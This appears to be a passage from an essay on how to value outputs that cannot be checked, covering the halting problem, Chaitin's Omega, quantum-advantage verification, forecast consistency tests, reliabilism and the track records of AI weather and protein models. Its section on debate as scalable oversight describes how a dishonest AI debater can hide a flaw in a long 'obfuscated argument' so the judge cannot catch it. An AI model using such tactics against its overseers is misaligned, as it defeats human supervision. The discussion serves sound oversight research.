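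Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Much of the gain is evidently lost between writing code and releasing a product, and checking is an obvious possible cause. But developers also have to decide what to build, make the parts work together and find users who want the result. Some of the extra activity may also be the same work split into smaller pieces. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would need to measure how long changes wait at each stage, or give some randomly chosen teams more reviewers and see whether they release more.

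## When an answer cannot be checked at all

The software company that merged changes without human review could have hired more reviewers. In other cases, an answer can't be checked at any price, or can't be checked soon enough for the check to be useful. Whether anyone could check it later depends on whether the obstacle is logic, the amount of computation needed, time, or the lack of an agreed standard.

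| Obstacle | Example of an output | Could a check become possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | "This program will never stop." | For some programs, but never for all |
| Computing cost | Samples from a large quantum computer | Yes, with faster computers or better algorithms |
| Time | "The sea will rise by less than a metre by 2100." | Yes, in 2100 |
| No agreed standard | "The younger patient should get the kidney." | Only if people agree on what counts as correct |

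### Programs that never halt

Someone who claims that a program halts can supply a certificate, namely the number of steps it takes. The receiver runs the program for that many steps and sees it stop. Nothing similar works for a claim that a program runs forever, because a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one.

It is sometimes possible to prove that a program runs forever, as with one that does nothing but jump back to its first line. But no trustworthy proof system can contain such a proof for every program that runs forever. If one did, a person could find out whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, shortest first. Eventually either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never will. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether programs halt, so such a proof system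 cannot exist.

Many mathematical questions take this form. Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an exception. An oracle that answered "the program never halts" would be asserting the conjecture without proving it.

### Chaitin's number Omega

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a way to pack the answers to all halting questions into one number. He starts with a finite list of programs in *From Philosophy to Program Size*. Suppose someone has 1,000 programs and learns that exactly 613 of them halt. They can run all 1,000 side by side until 613 have stopped, and then they know that the other 387 never will. A number up to 1,000 can be written in ten bits, so ten bits are enough to answer all 1,000 questions.

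Suppose the figure is wrong. If the source gives 612, the receiver will wrongly conclude that one of the programs never halts, but will discover the error when that program halts. If the source gives 614, the receiver will wait forever for one more program to halt, and will never learn whether the figure is wrong or the program is just slow.

Omega applies the same trick to every possible program. It is the probability that a computer halts if coin tosses supply its program bit by bit, so a halting program p with |p| bits contributes 2^(−|p|):

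Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt.

(No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1.)

Suppose a toy machine has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, of which 0 and 110 halt. Its Omega is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, or 0.101 in binary. Someone who knows these three binary digits can run all four programs and add up the contributions of those that halt. Once 0 and 110 have halted, the total is 0.625. If either of the others also halted, it would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to at least 0.75, which is too large for a number that begins 0.101 in binary, so neither of them halts.

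A real computer has infinitely many programs, so Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* describes a procedure in stages. Stage K runs every program of up to K bits for K seconds and adds up the contributions of those that have halted. The totals approach Omega from below. Once the first n digits of the total are correct, every program of up to n bits that will ever halt has already halted.

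This lets the receiver refute some false claims about Omega but not others. If its true value were 0.8 and a source claimed 0.7, the totals would eventually pass 0.7. If the source claimed 0.9, the totals would never reach it, but the receiver could never rule out that they would. Even the correct first n digits can be checked only in part, because the totals will eventually show that the digits aren't too high, but running programs can't show that they aren't too low.

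People can establish a few digits of Omega for a particular computer by other means. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives the first 64 for one simple machine. The calculation required finding all the halting programs of up to 84 bits and proving a limit on the contribution of longer programs, because a large number of them could together change an early digit. Chaitin showed that a theory whose axioms take up N bits can't determine many more than N digits, so any one theory can settle only finitely many.

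True digits from an oracle would still be almost useless in practice, because the number of stages needed to extract the answers grows faster than any computable function of n. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, uses the term "the irony of inscrutability" for having information without the computing power to use it.

### Value as saved work

*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, who proposed measuring the value of a message by the work its sender did that its receiver doesn't have to repeat. A table of the planets' positions for the next century saves its owner a long calculation, even though it contains no more information than the equations and starting positions behind it. A record of 1,000 coin tosses saves nobody any work, although it contains as much information as 1,000 bits can.

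Bennett's formal version, *logical depth*, is roughly the time a standard computer needs to produce a string from its shortest description. A row of ones is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. The coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program contains them and simply prints them. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) explains that the digits of π are deeper because their short program has to do more computation.

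Omega's digits are random in this sense, so they are shallow, while a table of which programs halt is deep. *A General Notion of Useful Information* (2009) credits Bennett with showing that random sequences are shallow and that the halting problem is deep. The digits determine the table, but someone who receives only the digits still has to do all the work of computing the table from them.

Depth therefore assigns a high value to an output that would save enormous work, even if nobody can check it. It also explains why "2 + 2 = 4" has little value despite being easy to check. Someone who receives the factors of RSA-260 already has the product, so the work saved is the 4,900 GPU-days of factoring.

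But depth does not depend on truth. If someone reversed every entry in the halting table, the new table would be just as deep, though every entry would be wrong. Depth also does not depend on whether anyone wants the work done. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives the example of a column from a pattern that a simple program draws row by row, where producing N digits takes about N² operations. The column may save its receiver a lot of computing, but only if they wanted those digits.

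A receiver also can't generally measure depth, because no program can compute it for every string. Bennett proved that no fast process can turn a shallow string into a deep one, a theorem that *Feasible Depth* calls the slow growth law. A source that does little computation therefore can't produce deep strings in quantity, but it can send random digits, and the receiver won't be able to tell them from a deep string.

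### Sampling from a quantum computer

Checking a quantum computer's output is often possible in principle but would take far too much computation. A quantum computer works on *qubits*, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. In *random circuit sampling*, experimenters choose a random sequence of operations, called a circuit, run it on n qubits and measure them. Each run yields a string of n bits. The circuit makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with those probabilities.

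No single string is right or wrong. With 53 qubits there are about 9 × 10^15 possible strings, too many to check whether each one appears as often as it should. Experimenters instead use the *linear cross-entropy score*. To calculate it, they average the ideal probabilities of the strings the machine returned, multiply by 2^n and subtract 1.

Suppose two qubits have four possible output strings with ideal probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A perfect machine returns each string with its ideal probability, so the average ideal probability of the strings it returns is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, and its score is 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46. A machine that picks strings uniformly at random averages 0.25 and scores 0. For large random circuits, a perfect machine scores about 1.

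But the ideal probabilities are hard to calculate on an ordinary computer. Google estimated that one calculation on its Willow chip would take a classical computer about 10^25 years, and Aaronson pointed out in *The Google Willow thing* that checking the result directly would take as long. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) estimates that the calculation for a newer IBM experiment would take about 10^22 operations per string. A computer that did 10^18 operations a second would need almost three hours per string. Measuring a score of 0.001, typical of such chips, takes about a million strings, so the check would last more than 300 years.

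Faking such a result is easier than checking it. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), simulating a machine with a fidelity of 0.1% takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to simulate a perfect one. Checking the samples still requires the ideal probabilities, which are equally hard to compute however bad the samples are.

Experimenters therefore score smaller circuits, or circuits of the same size with an easier structure, and extrapolate. The company Quantinuum also ran circuits forwards and then backwards, and measured how often the qubits returned to their starting state. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, calls this evidence "a proxy of a proxy" but still finds it convincing because several kinds of extrapolation agree. He compares the reasoning to the evidence for the Higgs boson. When he informally polled researchers in the field, fewer than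 half seemed to believe that a quantum computer had yet beaten classical ones.

One good test supports his argument, though only for the smallest of these experiments. When Google ran its 53-qubit experiment in 2019, nobody could calculate its score directly. Better simulation methods have since made that possible, and the true score matched the estimate within its margin of error.

The same progress undermined Google's other claim, its 2019 estimate that a classical computer would need 10,000 years to do what its chip did in 200 seconds. Classical computers can now match the chip's samples within minutes. Saying that a task is beyond classical computers means saying that no fast classical method exists, so the claim has the same weakness as a claim that a program has no security holes.

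The score is also open to cheating. *Correlations decide a shallow-circuit advantage* (2026) cites a classical algorithm that reached 5–12% of the reported scores. Hangleiter explains that such algorithms break the circuit into easy pieces at well-chosen places, which ruins the computation but keeps the score high. He accepts that a score alone may not be enough and relies on the experimenters' noise measurements to show that their machines did something better.

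### Three ways round the problem

In 2018 Urmila Mahadev devised a protocol that lets an ordinary computer check any feasible quantum computation, as long as the quantum computer can't break a certain kind of encryption. A related protocol, which tests only whether a machine is quantum, shows how such a check can work.

1. The verifier sends a function that gives the same output for two different inputs. Only the verifier has the secret key for finding both.
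2. The quantum computer applies the function to all inputs at once and reports one output. It is left with a combination of the two matching inputs.
3. The verifier asks at random either for one of the inputs or for an equation that links them.

A quantum computer can answer either question but not both, because measuring the combination destroys it. If an ordinary program could answer either question, running it once for each from the same saved state would give both answers, and getting both is as hard as breaking the encryption. Hangleiter estimates that these protocols need a quantum computer about as large as factoring does, which puts them beyond present machines.

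*Certified randomness* uses a deadline instead. A customer sends a new random circuit and demands samples within seconds, too quickly for anyone to simulate the circuit. The customer then scores the samples on a supercomputer, taking as long as necessary. A good score indicates that a quantum computer produced the samples and that they therefore contain real randomness. The circuits must be too hard to simulate in seconds but easy enough for the customer to simulate eventually.

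In October 2025 Google chose a task whose answer is a number that another quantum computer can reproduce. The chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs a qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures what has changed. The hard version repeats the round trip. On 65 qubits, it took 2.1 hours per circuit, while *Quantum Advantage* puts the time on the Frontier supercomputer at 3.2 years. Mi and Kechedzhi (2025) presented the result for Google in *A verifiable quantum advantage*.

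Google's quantum result is "verifiable" only in a weak sense. TechRepublic's *Google’s Latest Quantum Experiment Moves from Hype to Proof* quotes Google's definition, that the same machine or another of the same calibre gets the same answer. When the result came out, Science News' *Quantum ‘echoes’ reveal the potential of Google’s quantum computer* noted that no other quantum computer had yet confirmed it. Most people who receive such an answer don't own a quantum computer, and two machines with the same systematic error would agree on the same wrong answer.

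Google again had to estimate the accuracy of its largest runs from smaller ones of up to 40 qubits. At 40 qubits, where exact answers were available, the chip's signal-to-noise ratio was 3.9, compared with 1.1 for a classical approximation. Classical methods have not yet matched this experiment. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026), to which a Google researcher contributed, reports that another family of methods fails.

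### A certificate that made the task easier

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced an experiment meant to be both too hard for classical computers and certifiably accurate. "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, IBM's director of research.

In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) began with a circuit of *Clifford gates*, operations that ordinary computers can simulate easily. This let them measure its *fidelity*, or how close the machine came to the intended state on a scale from 0 to 1. They used extra qubits to detect faults and discarded every run that had one. They then added *T gates*, which make a circuit hard to simulate, only where they would not disturb the fault detection. Because the extra qubits still detected the same faults, the easy circuit's fidelity also applied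 to the hard one, with a small correction. For a circuit with 64 qubits and 314 T gates, they certified a fidelity of at least 0.349.

The certificate assumes that the T gates add no noise of their own and that the experimenters report honestly. Hangleiter notes that it is very easy to invent samples that pass tests of this kind, so the certificate would not convince a suspicious customer.

The claim about classical computers did not last. Other researchers simulated the first version, which had its qubits in a line, using about 159 hours of graphics-processor time. Martiel and colleagues then arranged the qubits in a ring. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues sampled the ring version on eight graphics processors in 864 seconds, compared with 870 seconds on IBM's chip (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). They certified a fidelity of at least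 0.908. Because they audited only 64 samples, even a perfect sampler could not have certified more than 0.911.

Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness to the fault detection. Good detectors leave few places for T gates, especially early in the circuit, and only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers. T gates near the end add little to the computation needed for a simulation. The fault detection that made the output checkable therefore also made it easier to reproduce, although Qiu and colleagues found counterexamples showing that this trade-off is not universal.

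Classical calculations also gave IBM's own samples a cross-entropy score of 0.390, which is consistent with the certified 0.349. So the certificate seems to have been accurate about the quality of the computation. It didn't cover the claim that classical computers couldn't keep up, which turned out to be wrong.

### Forecasts for a distant date

A forecast for 2100 is hard to check only because 2100 is a long way off. Suppose a city has to decide this year how high to build a sea wall, and a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the sea will rise by less than a metre by 2100. If the forecast is well founded, acting on it is worth the same 40 as before, with 100 to gain and 500 to lose, no matter when anyone learns the outcome. The forecast can therefore be valuable even though the city has no way to find out whether the 90% is well founded.

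Some forecasts can't be checked even once the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the sea will rise by less than 1.1 metres over the next 75 years. If it rises by more, the forecaster can say that this was the one time in ten. A single event can refute only a probability of 0 or 1, so people judge forecasters by their record over many forecasts, and nobody has such a record for events 75 years away.

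### Probabilities that must add up

People can check now whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that the sea will rise by less than a metre and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, not 110%. If the forecaster is willing to bet at these odds, a gambler can sell them a ticket for each outcome that pays 1 if that outcome happens. The gambler collects 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and pays out 1 whichever outcome happens.

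*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns this idea into a test for AI systems. It measures inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee against a market that set its prices from the forecasts by a logarithmic rule. If a and b are the probabilities given to a statement and its negation, this profit works out as

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the profit is about 0.0102, just over the 0.01 at which a forecaster fails. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.88 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but the profit is about 0.045, because the measure gives the same gap more weight near certainty. There are many other checks of this kind. For example, the chance that a bridge collapses by 2100 can't be lower than the chance that it collapses by 2050.

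Long before the outcome is known, a failed check proves that something is wrong. In the first example, at least one of the two probabilities must be off by 0.05 or more. But passing proves very little, because a forecaster who gives 0.99 and 0.01 passes, and so does one who gives 0.01 and 0.99.

Physicists use similar checks. In a second announcement on 30 July, IBM (2026) and the company Algorithmiq described a quantum simulation of an irregular material for which classical methods gave contradictory results. They varied the noise in the quantum computer, repeated the simulation on several processors and found that the results stayed stable. This is evidence against random faults, but it does not rule out an error common to all the processors.

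### Judgements without an agreed standard

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, and an AI system recommends the younger patient because she would gain more years of life. Doctors can examine the medical estimate, and they can test for bias by changing the patients' names and seeing whether the recommendation changes. But if one doctor thinks years of life should decide and another thinks time on the waiting list should, neither check will settle who is right.

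Judgements of taste also have parts that people can check. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. Both praise it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is emptied, an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. The key confirms the hints of leather and iron, but not that the wine was good.

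Some philosophers concluded that a claim that cannot possibly be checked isn't really a claim. A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that a sentence states a fact only if it is true by definition or if experience could count for or against it. Moral judgements fail this test, so he took them to express feelings. This applies the necessity version of the thesis about verifiability to meaning instead of value. The standard objection is that Ayer's principle seems to fail its own test. He could present it as a proposal about how to use the word "meaning", but then others are free to reject it.

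Bennett asks in his slides whether the theory of computation could supply a criterion of ethical or cultural value that doesn't depend on human preferences. Logical depth is a natural candidate. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* describes life as presumably the best example of a deep pattern, since it took evolution about a billion years to produce. Such depth might be a reason to preserve a rainforest, but the smallpox virus also has a long evolutionary history, and few people would preserve it for that reason.

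The value of an uncheckable moral judgement depends on whether moral questions have correct answers. If they do, the recommendation about the kidney may be right and worth following, just as a claim that a program never halts may be true without a proof. If they don't, the recommendation's reliability is undefined, because there is no share of correct outputs to measure. It could still be useful, for instance by pointing out a consideration the doctors had missed.

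### Debate before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge picks a winner. In training, only the winner receives a reward, so each system has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

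A game shows how debate works in theory. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win from some position in Hex, and the judge knows the rules but plays badly. One debater claims that the first player can and plays that side, while the other debater plays the opposite side. If both play perfectly, the first player wins exactly when the claim is true, so the judge only has to see who won. Every question in PSPACE translates into a game like this. Debate can therefore, in theory, answer the same questions as an interactive proof, without the judge having to choose random challenges or evaluate polynomials.

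Real debaters don't play perfectly, and this can favour the dishonest one. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater presents a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, and so cannot show it to the judge. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Brown-Cohen and others on protocols in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation.

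Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that in early tests, where people answered questions about a long text, debate often failed to make them more accurate than simple baselines. Later experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that human judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the mistakes under consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

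These results are encouraging, but consultancy is a weak baseline, since its adviser is wrong half the time and nobody contradicts it. The judges in Michael's experiment could also see which quotations came from the text, so part of their success came from ordinary checking.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured judges' beliefs before and after the debate. People improved, especially those who had been less confident. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall may be due to chance. The title is too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 did improve.

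*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight. All four became less likely to succeed as the supervised system grew stronger, but debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the system and its judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* has the two debaters work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

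Researchers needed questions with known answers to score the judges in these experiments. They have no such answers for the sea level in 2100 or for who should get the kidney, so the measured gains may not carry over. A debate about Hex ends with a finished game, and a debate about a text can end with a quotation. In a debate about the kidney, one system may catch the other in a false medical claim or an inconsistency. But if the two then disagree only about whether years of life matter more than time on the waiting list, the winner will depend on which doctor judges.

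## Relying on a source whose answers cannot be checked one by one

In early October 2026, conventional weather models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's AI model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, and it did. Nobody could have checked that forecast before the storm arrived, and how the model reached it still can't be fully explained. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says the lack of explanation makes him "a little uncomfortable", because forecasters like to know why a model gets the right answer. The US National Hurricane Center still uses the model, which has one of the best forecasting records of any.

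The main alternative to using verifiability as a measure of value is the view that an output may deserve trust because its source is reliable, even if nobody can check or explain that output.

### Steps that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide opacity into two problems. A machine may discard its steps too quickly for anyone to see them, or a person may have all the steps and still be unable to check them.

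A process can be opaque to one person and not to another. For example, someone who knows a processor's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque if human limits prevent anyone from knowing all the relevant steps. A computer that takes a billion steps a second completes 3.6 trillion in an hour. A person reading one step a second would need about 114,000 years to read them all.

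Humphreys concluded that the problem came from speed, because people could follow a computation that ran slowly enough. That seems right for a simulation that solves known equations, but not for a neural network. Someone who followed every multiplication in DeepMind's model would still not know why it predicted Florida.

Julian Newman objected that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, because people can inspect and correct a well-designed program one module at a time. Durán and Formanek replied that good engineering also creates opacity, because engineers design modules to hide details so that programmers don't have to think about them.

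### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek base their solution on Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, holds that researchers are justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they can follow its steps.

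Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether the results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis looks for results that very different models have in common.
- A history of successes and failures shows which methods tend to work.
- Experts judge whether the program suits its purpose. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

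As an example of robustness, they cite two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One modelled individual people, and the other modelled populations connected by travel. A result that appears in both is less likely to be an artifact of one model's design. But the two simulations used the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have caused errors in both.

Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek require reasons to think it is, because scientists spend a lot of effort looking for such reasons. Those reasons need support too. A simulation of segregation can't be trusted if the random-number generator that sets the starting positions is faulty, so somebody has to test the generator and then show that the test is reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

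In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types, all of which he places outside the algorithm.

| Type of indicator | Examples | A case where it was missing or came late |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Low error rates, tests on unfamiliar data | Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses |
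| Scientific practice | Established concepts, theories and expertise built into the program | A classifier that claimed to recognise criminals by their faces |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication, clinical trials | A drug that an AI system proposed for COVID-19, before other scientists pointed out its risks for some patients |

The face classifier is the hardest case for the theory. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how likely the network is to rank a randomly chosen "criminal" photo above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Durán misreads this score as meaning that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. He argues that no score could justify concluding from someone's face that they are a criminal, because the network has no connection to any scientific account of crime.

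The conclusion is sensible, but it's hard to reach by reliabilism alone. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. He doubts that the network would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If it didn't, it would be unreliable by his definition, but if it did, he would need another reason to reject its outputs. His demand for a connection to scientific knowledge looks a lot like a demand for at least a partial explanation.

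Others question the theory's foundations. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) argues that internal features may be essential to an artefact's reliability, so external indicators may not be enough. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out that two of the original four sources depend on experts who already have settled standards for using the model, but experts in medicine and criminal justice disagree about those standards. The theory may therefore presuppose the guidance it was meant to provide.

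### What 300 correct answers show

A defender of verifiability can point out that people know a source is reliable only because somebody checked some of its answers. A short calculation gives the number of answers they need to check.

Suppose a source has answered n independent questions, chosen at random from those it will face, and a perfect check found no errors. If its true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)^n. For e = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A source with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore answer 300 questions without a mistake less than 5% of the time.

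To find the general rule, set (1 − e)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small e the logarithm of 1 − e is about −e, so ne is about 3. With no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about

3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. It works well for n above 30. A claim of "under 1%" needs 300 cases without an error, and "under 0.1%" needs 3,000. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one error in 300 cases supports only "under 1.6%".

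The bound is a worst case rather than a best guess. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson describe a hospital that moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without any harm. The rule gives an upper limit of 3%, but the actual risk is probably much lower. For comparing treatments, they suggest an estimate of 2/(5n), which is 0.4% here. A hospital choosing between two procedures might prefer that estimate, but one that has to rule out a serious danger needs the upper limit.

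The 95% also does not mean that this particular source has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose a company tests 100 programs that each err 1% of the time. About five of them will pass 300 checks without a mistake. If the company buys one of those five and advertises its perfect record, customers will think the program is better than it is. The company should test the program it chose again on new cases.

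How many checks a receiver needs depends on the stakes. In the earlier decision model, if a mistake loses 500 times what a success gains, acting is worthwhile only when the error rate is below about 0.2%, and it takes about 1,500 checked cases without an error to support that rate. That may be a lot of checking, but the receiver does it once per source instead of once per output. If each check costs 50, then 300 checks cost 15,000, or 0.015 per answer over a million later answers. The receiver can rely on those later answers without checking them, provided they resemble the checked ones.

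### When a good record misleads

The calculation assumed that future questions would resemble the past ones, that the check would catch every error, and that all errors mattered equally. Each assumption can fail:

- Conditions change. A face-recognition program with an excellent record may fail when people start wearing surgical masks. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, whose early symptoms became less useful for prediction as the virus mutated. A model can also change its own conditions, as when a government relaxes a lockdown because of a forecast.
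- Disasters may be too rare to appear in the record. If a source makes a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 answers, there is a 97% chance that 300 checks will miss it.
- The sample may be unrepresentative. Some models classify medical images by the notes in the margins, which works until a hospital uses images without notes. A test on more images from the first hospital would not reveal the problem.
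- The checker may miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, at how many patients and for how long.
- Developers may have used the test cases to choose the model. Grote and colleagues explain that the statistical guarantee holds only if nobody looks at the test data until the choice is final.

Updates are also a problem, because once a company replaces its model, the existing track record is for the old model, even if the product has the same name.

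A source's reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors, although it had been more successful in the United States. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the recommendations were wrong, but Danish hospitals clearly couldn't have judged from its American record alone how useful it would be to them.

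Humphreys used the problem of rare disasters to object to reliabilism itself, arguing that one serious enough error can show that a source was never a basis for knowledge, even if the error hardly changes its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number exceeded that limit, and the rocket broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

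Durán replies to Humphreys by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a program makes an egregious mistake but gets the right answer when researchers run it again under similar conditions, the mistake was "epistemic bad luck", and they can still call the program reliable. If the mistake recurs, one of the indicators they relied on was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Durán classes the Ariane 5 failure as systematic.

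This helps engineers find the fault, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to use the program, who needs to know how often disasters happen and how much damage they do. If a program destroys one rocket in 200 at random, the next customer faces the same risk whatever happened to the last one. The Ariane 5 failure doesn't really count against learning from track records either, because the software's good record came from a different rocket and nobody had tested it adequately at the new speeds.

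### Weather models

Weather forecasting is close to the ideal case for trusting a source. Forecasters can soon compare every forecast with the actual weather, so they can score a model every day and notice when it gets worse. David Deutsch suggested that a forecaster's explanation helps people judge how reliable a forecast is, but they can also judge this from a long record of scores.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an AI model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has errors 5–15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables in forecasts of up to 15 days. It is also substantially better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, but it tends to underestimate their strength. A hurricane forecaster could therefore reasonably trust AIFS to predict a storm's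 track but not its strength.

DeepMind's model does well at both. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reports McNoldy's preliminary comparison of forecasts for 13 Atlantic storms in 2025. DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physics model. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, found that DeepMind's model beat all other computer guidance over the whole season, though *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) adds that it didn't do equally well on every storm.

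Thirteen storms is a small sample. Each storm had many forecasts, but they aren't independent, because a model that misjudges a storm on Monday may well misjudge it on Tuesday. Even if DeepMind's model had won on all 13, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule would show only that it wins on at least 79% of storms like them. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) cites later evidence from a DeepMind paper of August 2026, which found that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

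Record-breaking weather is a harder test for AI models, because they learned from past weather and a record, by definition, goes beyond it. Several studies found that physics-based models were still better at forecasting such extremes. But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were better at forecasting record-breaking heat over land, in every region and at every forecast length it examined.

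Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the scoring in earlier studies, which compared single forecasts meant to estimate different quantities. Suppose a model gives 30°C and 40°C a 50% chance each for tomorrow. If it was trained to minimize average squared error, its single forecast will be 35°C, which would miss a record of 40°C. A model that reports probabilities would get credit for the 50% it gave to 40°C. A track record therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on what happened.

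Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center blend several models, both AI and physics-based, partly because individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Blending them gives forecasters some protection if one model fails in new conditions, as long as the others don't fail in the same way.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Determining the shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, and biologists test such programs in a competition called CASP. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published, so the developers can't tune their programs to the answers.

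In the 2020 competition, AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was about 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein.

AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure. These scores are more useful than an overall error rate because biologists can see which parts to doubt, but the scores need testing too. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). They found that roughly 10% of what it predicted with the highest confidence was substantially wrong.

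A weather forecast can be checked against the weather that follows, but a protein prediction is checked only if a laboratory decides to test it. AlphaFold's public database contains more than 200 million predictions, hundreds of times the number of structures that experimenters have determined. Those experimental structures aren't a random sample, because proteins that don't hold a stable shape are hard to study by the usual methods. The experimental record is therefore least informative about the proteins for which biologists have the least other evidence.

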